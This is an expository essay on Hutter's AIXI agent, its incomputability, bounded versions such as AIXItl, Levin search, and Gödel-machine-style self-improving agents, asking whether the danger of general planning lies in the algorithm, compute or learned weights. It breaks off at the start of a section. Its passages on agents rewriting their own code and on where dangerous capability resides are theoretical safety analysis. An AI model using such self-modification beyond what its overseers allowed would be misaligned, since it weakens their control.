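# AIXI and the location of danger in general planning: the algorithm, the compute or the learned model

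## The agent AIXI and the question it raises

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that plans as well as possible in a world it initially knows nothing about. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter published it in 2000 and expanded on it in a 2005 book. AIXI combines two older theories. Decision theory specifies how an agent should act when it knows how likely each outcome is. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, published in 1964, supplies those likelihoods when nobody knows them. AIXI puts Solomonoff's likelihoods into the formula from decision theory, and the resulting definition fits on one line.

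No computer can evaluate that line exactly, and the programs that approximate it directly have mastered only small tasks. AIXI is a complete description of an ideal general planner and has been in print for a quarter of a century, yet nobody has built a dangerous machine from it. This raises the question of where the danger of general planning lies. It might lie in knowing how to plan in general, or in the computing power, the model of the world and the trained shortcuts that a working planner needs.

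### Agents, environments and rewards

In this theory, an agent is anything that sends out actions and takes in responses, and the environment is whatever receives the actions and responds. In each cycle of their interaction, the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation (a camera image, for example) and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. The horizon is the last cycle whose reward the agent takes into account.

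Shane Legg and Hutter illustrate the set-up with a coin game in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which proposes a measure of machine intelligence. Someone tosses two fifty-cent coins, and the player guesses how many heads will come up. A right guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is either a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the policy of always guessing one earns fifty cents a round on average. Always guessing none or always guessing two earns half as much. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice this in the history and change its guess.

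The reward takes the place of a stated goal. The agent's task is always to collect as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns it. A chess environment might give a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. Rewards this sparse make planning necessary. Hutter points out in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the first statement of AIXI, that an agent that maximised only its next reward would play very bad chess.

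If the agent knows the probability of every response to every action, a standard procedure called expectimax gives the best policy. It starts with the last cycle before the horizon and finds, for every history that could lead there, the action with the highest average reward. It then moves back one cycle and does the same, now including the rewards from later choices, and repeats this until it reaches the present. Hutter claims no novelty for any of this. Outside board games and textbook exercises, however, the agent does not know these probabilities in advance.

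### Every program as a hypothesis

Solomonoff's answer was to treat every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. Defining "every program" precisely requires a fixed computer, and the theory uses a Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of computation. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. Some Turing machines are universal, which means they can simulate any other Turing machine when given its description and input (Bédard, 2025, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*). The theory picks one universal machine as its reference machine, and a program is a string of bits that this machine reads.

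The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Bédard uses the first ten billion digits of pi as an example. Someone who only counted how often each digit occurs would take them for noise, and a code based on those counts needs more than three bits per digit. But a short program can print them all by summing a known series. Most strings of random coin tosses, however, have no description much shorter than themselves.

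Complexity depends on the reference machine, but only up to a constant. The shortest Lisp program and the shortest Python program for the same object differ in length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the size of a translator between the languages. This constant is negligible for very long objects but not for short programs, which will matter below.

The universal prior is Solomonoff's weighting of hypotheses. It gives a program of length *l* bits the weight 2^−*l*, which is the chance that the first *l* tosses spell out that program when the reference machine is fed coin tosses. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. No valid program may be the opening stretch of another, because the sum of the weights could then be infinite. This condition keeps the sum to at most 1, so the weights can serve as probabilities.

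The weighting is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. *Universal Intelligence* gives the example of an intelligence test that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next. The universal prior assigns some weight to both hypotheses, but far more to the simpler one.

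*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a foundation for it. The objection has some force, since the mathematics does not prove that the real world is simple. It does prove that the agent can recover from a wrong first guess. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) shows that if the gap between the prior's predictions and the true probabilities is squared and summed over all cycles, the expected total never exceeds K(μ) ln 2, where K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the true environment μ. If the shortest description of the environment is 1,000 bits long, the expected total is at most 693 however long the agent runs, so the gap must shrink towards zero in the long run. A complicated world slows the learning but does not prevent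 it. However, the guarantee covers only the consequences of actions the agent takes, and the agent may stay permanently wrong about the consequences of the others.

### The equation, read from the inside out

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the definition in a single line. With each observation and its reward written together as one response *e*, the action that AIXI takes in cycle *k* is

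$$\arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q \in Q} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *a* is an action, *r* is the reward contained in a response, *m* is the horizon, *q* is a program for the reference machine, ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, and *Q* is the set of programs that still count. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

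The last sum adds up the weights of the programs in *Q*, which are those that print exactly the responses *e*₁ to *e*ₘ when fed the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ. The part of this sequence before cycle *k* has already happened, and a program that gets any of those responses wrong is permanently excluded. The rest, from cycle *k* on, is one possible future. The sum is therefore the total weight of the programs that match the history so far and also predict that future.

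The square bracket to the left of it contains the total reward that this future would bring. Multiplying this total by the weight is the first step in computing an ordinary average.

The alternating max and Σ signs further left are the expectimax procedure. Each Σ averages over what the environment might send back, and each max picks the best action given the responses received by then. They alternate because the agent sees the response to each action before choosing the next. The "arg max" at the far left returns the best action rather than its value.

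The sum covers noisy environments even though every *q* is a deterministic program, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones. Hutter deliberately left out the division that would turn the weights into proper probabilities, because dividing every option by the same number cannot change which option is largest.

Veness and colleagues divide the formula into two parts. The max and Σ signs do the planning, and the sum over programs does the learning. AIXI has no separate mechanism for updating beliefs, because programs drop out of the sum when the history contradicts them. It also has no bonus for curiosity. It tries an unfamiliar action only when the information is likely to gain it more reward before the horizon than it gives up by trying.

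### One decision worked by hand

To see how the parts work together, suppose the agent has three candidate programs, of 3, 5 and 6 bits. It must choose between Left and Right, with one cycle remaining before the horizon. The 3-bit program predicted a reward in an earlier cycle, but none came, so the history rules it out.

| Program | Weight under the prior | Weight after the history | Reward for Left | Reward for Right |
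|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | ruled out | – | – |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 2/3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 6 bits | 1/64 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.9 |

Before the history came in, the 3-bit program carried 8/11 of the total weight and dominated every decision. With it gone, the other two share what remains. The 5-bit program has twice the weight of the 6-bit program, because it is one bit shorter, which gives 2/3 and 1/3. The values of the two actions are then

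Left: 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.267

Right: 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.300

AIXI goes Right, although Left is better under the more probable program, because a one-in-three chance of a reward of 0.9 has a higher expected value (0.3) than a two-in-three chance of 0.4 (about 0.27). AIXI weights the rewards under each program by that program's probability, rather than acting as if the most probable program were true.

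The margin is small, and a change in program length alone can reverse it. If the longer program had 7 bits instead of 6, the weights would be 4/5 and 1/5, Left would be worth 0.320 and Right 0.180, and AIXI would go Left. A different reference machine could easily add that one bit, so the constant matters for short programs.

With two cycles left, the example also shows why max and Σ have to alternate. Assume that each program gives the same rewards in both cycles. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance could do no better than Right both times, for an expected total of 0.600. AIXI can choose its second action after seeing the first reward. If it goes Right and receives 0.9, it knows that the 6-bit program is the true one and goes Right again, for a total of 1.8. If it receives nothing, it knows that the 5-bit program is true and switches to Left, for a total of 0.4. The expected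 total is 1/3 × 1.8 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.867, compared with 0.833 if it starts with Left and adapts in the same way.

### What "optimal" means here

In an early statement of the theory, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter (2000) offers strong arguments that the agent "behaves optimal in any computable environment". Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because in the worked example the agent's choice has a two-in-three chance of earning nothing when the other choice would have earned 0.4.

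*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, states the claim more narrowly. AIXI has the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. In any single environment, some other agent may do better. *Universal Intelligence* illustrates this with a story. A questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?". Every "Yes" wins the note and every "No" loses it. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says "Yes" without thinking, but in this game the thirteenth "Yes" gets the player shot. A player not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say "No" and live. AIXI would very probably say "Yes" and be shot, even though "Yes" was the best choice on the evidence.

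Hutter also proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. But an agent can meet this standard and still do poorly in most environments people care about. All of these guarantees depend on the prior, and they can mean very little if the reference machine is badly chosen.

The same average gives a measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter started from an informal definition, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula for the score of a policy π:

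$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

In the Legg-Hutter measure, *E* is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V is the total reward the policy can expect in environment μ, and 2^−K(μ) is the familiar weight in favour of simple environments. Like AIXI, the measure cannot be computed exactly.

The measure gives higher scores to agents that do well in many environments. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because it is superb at chess but useless in every other environment. Chess is also fairly complex, so it carries little weight. A crude agent scores higher by keeping a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation and trying a random action one time in ten.

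*Universal Intelligence* acknowledges that its measure grew out of the equations for AIXI. AIXI is therefore the most intelligent agent by construction, and its top score is weaker evidence than it seems. Whether the result is interesting depends on whether an average over all computable worlds captures what people mean by intelligence, and Genewein and colleagues concede that a critic might care only about performance in our own world. They add that a more specialised learner, such as a large neural network, may well beat AIXI on a particular set of tasks. AIXI is certain to overtake such a learner only as the set grows broader.

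### Planning knowledge that belongs to no domain

Most planning software has knowledge of a particular subject built in and would be useless without it. A chess program contains the rules of chess, and a route planner contains a map. AIXI's equation has terms only for actions, observations, rewards and programs, none of which is specific to any subject.

One can get to AIXI by removing domain knowledge from an agent in steps. An agent with a single, fixed model of its environment can plan but cannot learn. An agent with a dozen weighted candidate models can learn which one is right, but the designer still uses domain knowledge to choose the dozen. Veness and colleagues describe AIXI as the limiting case of enlarging this collection, an agent whose collection is the largest that a Turing machine can express. Its designer contributes no knowledge of chess or roads and assumes only that some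 program could generate the environment and that shorter programs deserve more weight.

Because AIXI is so general, it starts out ignorant. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain and remarks that it would be "born" with essentially no knowledge of our world. It would have to learn vision, language and the use of its limbs from scratch, and without a teacher it would run out of battery. At first it would be less competent than a chess program or even a thermostat, but in time it would learn all of these things, and faster than an agent with equally few preconceptions and a worse method.

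This makes AIXI a good test case. If general planning knowledge has any power without facts about the world or practical shortcuts, AIXI has all of that power.

### Five things that "the algorithm" can mean

Whether the danger of general planning lies in knowing the algorithm depends on what "algorithm" means, because people use the word for several different things when they talk about AI. Chess is a convenient example for separating these meanings.

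AIXI specifies which action is best but gives no feasible way to find it. The rule "Follow every line of play to the end of the game and choose the move that does best against the best replies" specifies perfect chess in the same sense. The rule is correct and easy to understand, but following it would take far too much computation. Veness and colleagues compare AIXI to the minimax principle in decision theory, which defines optimal behaviour for an agent that can ignore how much computation it needs.

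A specification can still be an achievement. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) considers what would happen if computation were unlimited. Perfect chess would become trivial, but driving a car or surviving in the wild would not, because nobody had written down what solving those problems means. AIXI supplies that missing definition rather than an engineering solution.

Compute is the amount of calculation available. Unlimited compute would turn the specification into a player, but no realistic amount does. Genewein and colleagues observe that giving more compute to brute-force search fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, including chess. The gains have come from better search methods.

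Searching better usually means using learned heuristics, which are trained shortcuts that replace search. For example, a network can estimate who is winning from a chess position without playing the game out. AIXI has no learned heuristics and doesn't need them, because it examines everything.

The world model is the part of an agent that predicts what will follow from each action. In chess it is the rules, which fit on a page and never change, so it is easy to overlook. No short, fixed set of rules exists for running a company or breaking into a computer network. An agent that does either needs a world model with a great deal of knowledge about people, machines and institutions, and someone or something has to acquire that knowledge.

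Finally, there is the training recipe, the practical methods (architecture, data, optimisation) that turn compute into a world model and a set of heuristics that work. It is separate from both the statement of what is best and the finished network.

| | In AIXI | In an agent built on a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | the one-line equation | a training objective, such as low prediction error or high reward |
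| Training recipe | none | architecture, data and optimisation method |
| Compute | unlimited | large but finite |
| World model | every program that fits the history | what the network has absorbed from its data |
| Learned heuristics | none | trained estimates of which steps look promising |

The distinction people most often miss is between a specification and a recipe. Genewein and colleagues compare it to the difference between thermodynamics and a modern combustion engine. Thermodynamics sets the limits that every engine must obey, but it doesn't explain how to build one.

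They also warn against comparing AIXI, which starts out knowing nothing, with a trained language model, which knows a great deal. AIXI is a way of learning, so its counterpart is an untrained architecture together with its training method. To compare AIXI with a trained model, one would first have to give it the same training data. The two would then differ only in the amount of computation they need, not in knowledge.

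Each meaning of "the algorithm" has a different practical consequence. If the specification were the hazard, it would have been public since 2000, and secrecy could no longer contain it. If the recipe is the hazard, a published paper or a departing employee can spread it. A hazard that lies mainly in compute depends on chips and data centres, which are large and visible. A hazard in the world model and heuristics is stored in the weights of a trained network, a file that a thief can copy.

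AIXI has been in print for a long time without causing harm. This is good evidence that a complete specification of general planning does not, by itself, give anyone dangerous abilities. It is weak evidence about practical recipes for building a general planner, because AIXI does not contain one. A method that turned modest compute into a capable general planner would also be "just an algorithm", perhaps a short one, and nothing in the history of AIXI shows that publishing it would be safe.

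## Why AIXI cannot be computed, and what bounded versions cost

AIXI has harmed nobody partly because no program can evaluate its equation exactly, however long it runs. Bounded versions finish in principle, but all except the smallest need more computation than the universe could have performed.

### Programs that never answer

To evaluate the equation, a computer has to add up the weights of all programs that match the history. The obvious method is to run every program on the past actions, a few steps at a time in rotation, and compare its output with the responses that arrived. But a program that has printed nothing so far may be stuck in an endless loop or may be one step away from the right answer, and running it longer can confirm only the second possibility.

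A general method for telling these cases apart would solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. Suppose someone had written a checker that could. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the verdict is "halts", and halts if the verdict is "loops", so the checker would be wrong about that program.

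AIXI's choice of action can depend on a single program that is still running and has produced no output. In the worked example of the previous section, the programs of 5 and 6 bits made Right worth 0.300 and Left 0.267. Suppose now that the 3-bit program is still running, rather than having made a wrong prediction. If it eventually prints the correct history and predicts a reward of 1 for Left and 0 for Right, it takes 8/11 of the total weight, making Left worth 0.80 and Right 0.08. If it loops forever, Right still has the higher value. Even after running the program for a billion steps without output, we cannot tell which action AIXI would take.

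The argument so far rules out only one method of computing AIXI's actions, but *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no method works. If some program computes AIXI's actions, a programmer can build an environment that contains a copy of it. The environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the first deviation. This environment is also a program, so it has some fixed positive weight *w* in AIXI's sum. If AIXI follows its own policy there, it receives only zeros, and the reward it expects from continuing eventually falls below *w*. Deviating has an expected value of at least *w*, on a scale where a reward of 1 in every remaining cycle counts as 1. AIXI must therefore deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction. The proof works for every choice of reference machine.

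### Degrees of incomputability

Logicians rank incomputable questions by difficulty in the arithmetical hierarchy. The rank depends on how often "there is" and "for all" alternate in the question. A program halts if there is a step at which it stops, so running it long enough will confirm that it halts if it does. To halt on every input, it must have such a step for all inputs, which no finite amount of running can confirm or refute. Each further alternation adds a level. A machine could move up one level if it had an oracle, an imaginary device that answers every halting question about the level below.

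The most important boundary for AI is the one around limit computable questions. A question is limit computable if some program prints a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. The halting problem qualifies because a program can print "never halts", run the program in question, and print "halts" if it stops. Ordinary computers can approach the answers to limit computable questions, but not to questions higher in the hierarchy. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal agent ought to be limit computable, because otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practice.

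Whether AIXI passes this test depends on the definition of the value of an infinite future, and on whether the agent must find the best action or only one within a small margin ε of it. Hutter's 2005 book used a definition that Leike and Hutter call iterative, and they propose a recursive one instead. In the table, Δ⁰₂ means limit computable, and Δ⁰₃ and Δ⁰₄ are the next levels up.

| Definition of value (infinite horizon) | Exactly optimal AIXI | AIXI within ε of optimal |
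|---|---|---|
| Iterative | at most Δ⁰₄; not limit computable on some reference machines | at most Δ⁰₃; not limit computable on some reference machines |
| Recursive | at most Δ⁰₃; at least as hard as the halting problem on some reference machines | limit computable (Δ⁰₂) |

Finding an exactly optimal action is one level harder in the arithmetical hierarchy than finding a nearly optimal one, because actions can tie. If two actions have the same value, either will do, but a program that keeps refining its estimates may switch between them forever. An agent that accepts any action whose value is within ε of the best avoids this.

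The iterative definition adds another level of incomputability because it counts only the rewards in futures that go on forever. Leike and Hutter give an example in which one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives a tiny reward once and the environment continues without further reward. The iterative agent chooses the tiny reward. It therefore fails to maximise expected reward, which is a good reason to prefer the recursive definition even apart from computability.

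The 2015 paper treats the iterative definition as standard, which places AIXI at Δ⁰₄, and presents the recursive version as an improvement. The later journal version, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017), uses the recursive definition throughout, so its main bound for AIXI is Δ⁰₃. Both abstracts state that AIXI is not limit computable, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats this. The proofs support that claim only for the iterative definition, and only with a specially chosen reference machine. For the recursive definition, the proofs show that exact AIXI is incomputable on every reference machine and at least as hard as the halting problem on some. But the halting problem is limit computable, so these results leave open whether exact recursive AIXI is too.

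Limit computability is a weak consolation in any case. Hutter describes the convergence as extremely slow and of no direct practical use.

The same papers show that if the agent already has a correct, computable model of its environment, a program can find a policy within ε of optimal and be sure of finishing. The incomputability therefore comes from the learning half of AIXI's equation, the sum over every possible world model, rather than from the planning half. Planning can still take a great deal of computation. With ten actions, ten possible responses and twenty cycles to go, brute-force expectimax has to examine 10⁴⁰ futures.

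Incomputability also limits what AIXI can learn. Its hypotheses are programs, and no program computes AIXI, so they exclude any world that contains a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a repair that uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that, for any finite set of outputs, there is a limit-computable oracle of this kind, meaning that a program can approximate its answers with guesses that eventually settle. Universal agents therefore need no more powerful device to model one another.

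### AIXItl, a version that finishes

Hutter responded to AIXI's incomputability with AIXItl, which limits computation to *t* steps per cycle and program length to *l* bits. According to Hutter, simply keeping AIXI's equation and dropping every program that is too long or too slow would be practically useless, because the result would still plan by brute force, which fails even at chess.

Each program in AIXI's equation is a hypothesis about the environment, whereas each program in AIXItl is a candidate for the whole agent and may plan by any method. Each candidate outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will go on to collect. If AIXItl simply followed the highest estimate, an exaggerated estimate could win, so it admits only candidates with a formal proof that their estimate never exceeds the true expected reward under the universal prior.

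Although the true expected reward is incomputable, a candidate program can provably avoid overestimating it by approaching it from below. The candidate can run the environment programs for a limited time and count only the rewards from those that have already matched the history. If rewards are never negative, the remaining programs can only add to the total, so the estimate cannot be too high.

The procedure is as follows:

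1. Write out every string of bits of a chosen length and keep those that are valid proofs that some program's estimates are never too high.
2. Discard any of these programs that is longer than *l* bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history for at most *t* steps each. If a program does not finish in time, set its estimate to zero.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate, record the response, and return to step 3.

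Hutter proves that the winning estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. If some such program outperforms humans, AIXItl will too, given enough extra time. The code for AIXItl is very short, since its length grows only with the logarithm of the limits. Unlike AIXI, which is a specification, AIXItl is an algorithm in the strict sense. Hutter outlined a time-bounded agent of this kind in 2000, so a short, complete and general algorithm has been public for as long as the AIXI equation.

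The guarantee does not cover a program that plays superbly but whose moves cannot be justified with a provable estimate. The winner can also change from one cycle to the next, so each candidate has to be able to continue a strategy that another started. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through.

### The cost in numbers

There are about 2^*l* programs of up to *l* bits, and each may run for *t* steps, so choosing each action takes on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps. The table assumes *t* is a million steps, which an ordinary computer can run in a fraction of a second. For comparison, a frontier training run takes about 10²⁶ operations, and the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations in its history.

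| Longest program | Steps per action | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 66 bits (about 8 bytes) | 10²⁶ | one frontier training run |
| 100 bits | 10³⁶ | ten billion training runs |
| 379 bits (about 47 bytes) | 10¹²⁰ | Lloyd's limit for the universe |
| 1,000 bits (125 bytes) | 10³⁰⁷ | 10¹⁸⁷ times Lloyd's limit |

Better hardware hardly changes this, since a computer a thousand times faster allows programs only ten bits longer. 125 bytes is enough for only about twenty English words. A neural network with a billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 billion bits, and AIXItl could consider it only if *l* were at least that large. Very short programs are unlikely to be adequate substitutes, because Legg has proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be roughly that complex itself.

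The table also leaves out the search for proofs in step 1, which takes on the order of *P*² × 2^*P* steps for proofs of *P* bits. AIXItl runs this search only once, but a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. Proofs of 1,000 bits would take about 10³⁰⁷ steps before the first action, so even the 100-bit version is infeasible.

### Optimal algorithms with enormous constants

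The factor of 2^*l* comes from blind search through programs, and it appears in other general methods too. The best known is Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973. It is for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a large number, where you can check the answer by multiplying the factors. It runs all programs in parallel, gives each program of length *l* a 2^−*l* share of the computing time, and stops at the first answer that passes the check.

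If a program *l* bits long can solve a problem and check the answer in a given time, Levin search needs at most 2^*l* times as long. Theorists call the method optimal because this factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem. But if a 100-bit program takes one second, Levin search is only guaranteed to finish within about 4 × 10²² years.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduces the multiplying factor to 5. The algorithm spends a tenth of its time listing proofs, in search of programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time limit. Another tenth goes on working out those limits for the input at hand. The remaining 80% goes on running whichever program currently has the best limit, with a number of steps that doubles at each attempt. For an input *x*, the total time is at most

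$$5 \cdot t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

Here *p* is any program that provably solves the problem, t_p(x) is its proven time limit, and the middle term covers the work of calculating that limit. Nobody needs to know *p* in advance. For example, there may be an undiscovered method for multiplying large matrices that is much faster than any known one. If proofs of its correctness and speed exist, Hutter's algorithm already multiplies sufficiently large matrices in no more than about five times the time that method needs.

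The weakness is in the constants, which do not depend on *x*. The last one, *c*, is about 40 × 2^(*P*+1) × *P*², where *P* is the length of the proof in bits. With a proof of 1,000 bits, it exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps, so "sufficiently large" means larger than any matrix anyone could store. Hutter calls the constants "tremendous" and hopes that better theorem provers would reduce them. He ends the paper by asking whether the search for asymptotically fastest programs typically produces programs that are slow at practical sizes. The paper's examples suggest that it does, though he adds that this may only reflect our inability to do better. Levin search has solved some fairly difficult machine learning problems despite its large factor.

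### The Gödel machine and its successors

AIXItl and Hutter's fastest algorithm both use a fixed method to search for proofs. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. Its starting code contains axioms that describe its hardware, its software, its goal and whatever its designers know about the environment. While the program works on its task with some ordinary method, it also looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite immediately would bring more reward than leaving the code as it is. When it finds one, it makes the change.

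A program that leaves its code as it is can keep searching for a better rewrite. A proof that switching now is better therefore also accounts for any rewrites the program might have found later. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the initial search method.

To keep this guarantee, the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so the machine will always miss some good rewrites. In practice the limit is much tighter, because the machine must find a first proof with its original proof search before it can improve that search. Instead of listing proofs one by one, Schmidhuber's version tests short programs that write proofs, which helps with long proofs that follow a regular pattern. Proofs that a change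 to a large piece of software will help in a messy environment are unlikely to follow such a pattern.

Later systems named after the Gödel machine do not require a proof that each change is beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that most useful changes cannot in practice be proved beneficial, because the effect of a new tool, for example, depends on how the underlying model was trained. They test each change on coding benchmarks instead. Their system started as a simple coding agent made up of a trained language model and a scaffold, the ordinary software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools. In each of 80 rounds, an agent from a growing archive examined logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The modified agent entered the archive if it still ran and could still edit code.

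Over these rounds the success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software repair tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Progress was smaller when the original agent made all the modifications or when each new agent replaced the last one. The archive matters because testing, unlike Schmidhuber's proofs, can leave the search stuck with an agent that no small change improves. Testing also assumes, as a proof would not, that an agent that scores better on coding tasks is better at improving itself.

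The language model stayed frozen, so only the scaffold improved. Zhang and colleagues write that their framework could in principle let an agent rewrite its own training scripts and train a new model, but they left this out, mainly because training takes so much computation. The trained model also suggested which changes to try, and 80 attempts were enough, whereas a blind search for even a 100-bit program may have to go through 10³⁰ candidates. Self-modification therefore became practical as much through this learned heuristic as through the switch from proof to testing.

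Later systems extend the approach. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, places the Darwin Gödel Machine between the earlier Gödel Agent and the later Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group. *Hyperagents* (2026) also makes the procedure that proposes changes modifiable, which was fixed and handwritten in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) still describes the original design as mathematically optimal, but links the recent success of self-improving software to the price of computation, which was about 10⁸ times higher in 1987.

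### What the bounds leave open

AIXItl's computation time includes a factor of 2^*l*, but nobody has shown that every general agent needs that much time. In Hutter's judgement, removing the factor without giving up universality will "almost certainly be a very difficult task", but this has not been proved.

The incomputability proofs depend on environments built to defeat the agent. One contains a copy of AIXI's program. In another, Leike and Hutter make the best action depend on whether an endless search will ever succeed, and choose the reference machine so that this environment carries a large share of the weight. Code-breaking is a less artificial case. Hutter points out that AIXI would need very little data to learn to read messages encrypted with RSA, a standard public-key system, because the rule for decrypting them has a short description. Following the rule without the secret key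 means factoring an enormous number. An agent has to cope with all such puzzles to do well in every computable environment, but not to run a company.

Planning takes much less computation in some environments than in others. If the agent can see the full state of its world and knows the rules, planning time grows only polynomially with the number of states, but the general problem is undecidable when parts of the state are hidden. Veness and colleagues obtained a working program, MC-AIXI-CTW, partly by considering a much smaller class of environments than AIXI does. People plan well enough in the real world with brains of limited size, so unless brains do something that no computer can, a practical algorithm exists for at least the environments that people deal with.

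Such an algorithm may not be short, and people might not be able to derive it from AIXI. Hutter raises the possibility that evolution, with its enormous amount of computation, has stored information in our genes that guides human reasoning and that no short program could regenerate in a reasonable time. In that case, nobody could get from a simple definition of intelligence to an efficient agent by ingenuity alone. Hutter considers this a serious worry but gives no evidence that it is true, and the theorems are equally compatible with a short, efficient method that nobody has found yet.

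## How much information a general predictor must contain

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that a program able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. The theorem also covers agents, because they have to predict the results of their actions. It seems to rule out a short general method, but compute can replace the information the program must contain for any sequence that a physical process could produce. That information is also not about the world, so the proof does not support the conclusion that a powerful agent's power lies in what it knows about the world.

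### A sequence that defeats its predictor

A predictor, in Legg's sense, is a program that reads the bits of a sequence so far and predicts the next one. It can use unlimited time, memory and data. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, even if nobody can tell which mistake was the last.

Short predictors can learn some very complex sequences. A program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in endless zeros, including one that starts with a million random bits. Legg asked whether a short program could learn all sequences up to some high complexity.

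For every predictor *p*, there is a sequence ω whose every bit *p* predicts wrongly. The first bit is the opposite of what *p* predicts from an empty input, and each later bit is the opposite of what *p* predicts from the bits before it. A program that generates ω needs only the code of *p* and a few fixed lines that run it and flip its predictions. The complexity of ω is therefore at most K(*p*) + *c*, where the constant *c* is the same for every predictor.

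Now suppose that *p* can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*. It cannot learn ω, so ω must be more complex than *n*:

$$n < K(\omega) \le K(p) + c$$

The complexity of *p* is therefore greater than *n* − *c*. Random guessing does not help, because the generating program can compute which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and output that bit. The predictor then does no better than a coin toss on the resulting sequence.

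### The missing information is a count

Legg also constructed a predictor that is barely longer than the theorem requires. The natural way to learn all sequences of complexity up to *n* is to run every program of up to *n* bits and predict with one whose output matches the data. But because of the halting problem, the predictor cannot compute which programs will eventually stall. Legg's predictor uses its extra bits to store *h*, the number of these programs that go on printing forever. After seeing *k* bits, it runs the programs until *h* of them have each printed *k* + 1 bits, then predicts the next bit with the first one that matches the data.

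Suppose there are ten candidate programs, of which six print forever and four eventually stall. The predictor may go wrong at first, because the six that finish in time may include one that will stall later. But the four that stall print only a limited number of bits, so once the data are longer than that, only the other six can qualify, and the mistakes eventually stop.

There are fewer than 2^(*n*+1) programs to count, so *h* takes about *n* bits to write down. For *n* = 1,000, *h* and a marker for where it ends take about 1,021 bits, not counting a fixed piece of code.

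This number depends only on *n* and the reference machine, so it contains no facts about physics, people or computer networks. Legg writes that the extra information in such predictors "cannot be learnt just through observing the sequence". A learned world model does get its contents from observation, so the theorem is not evidence that an agent's power lies in that model.

### Paying in compute instead

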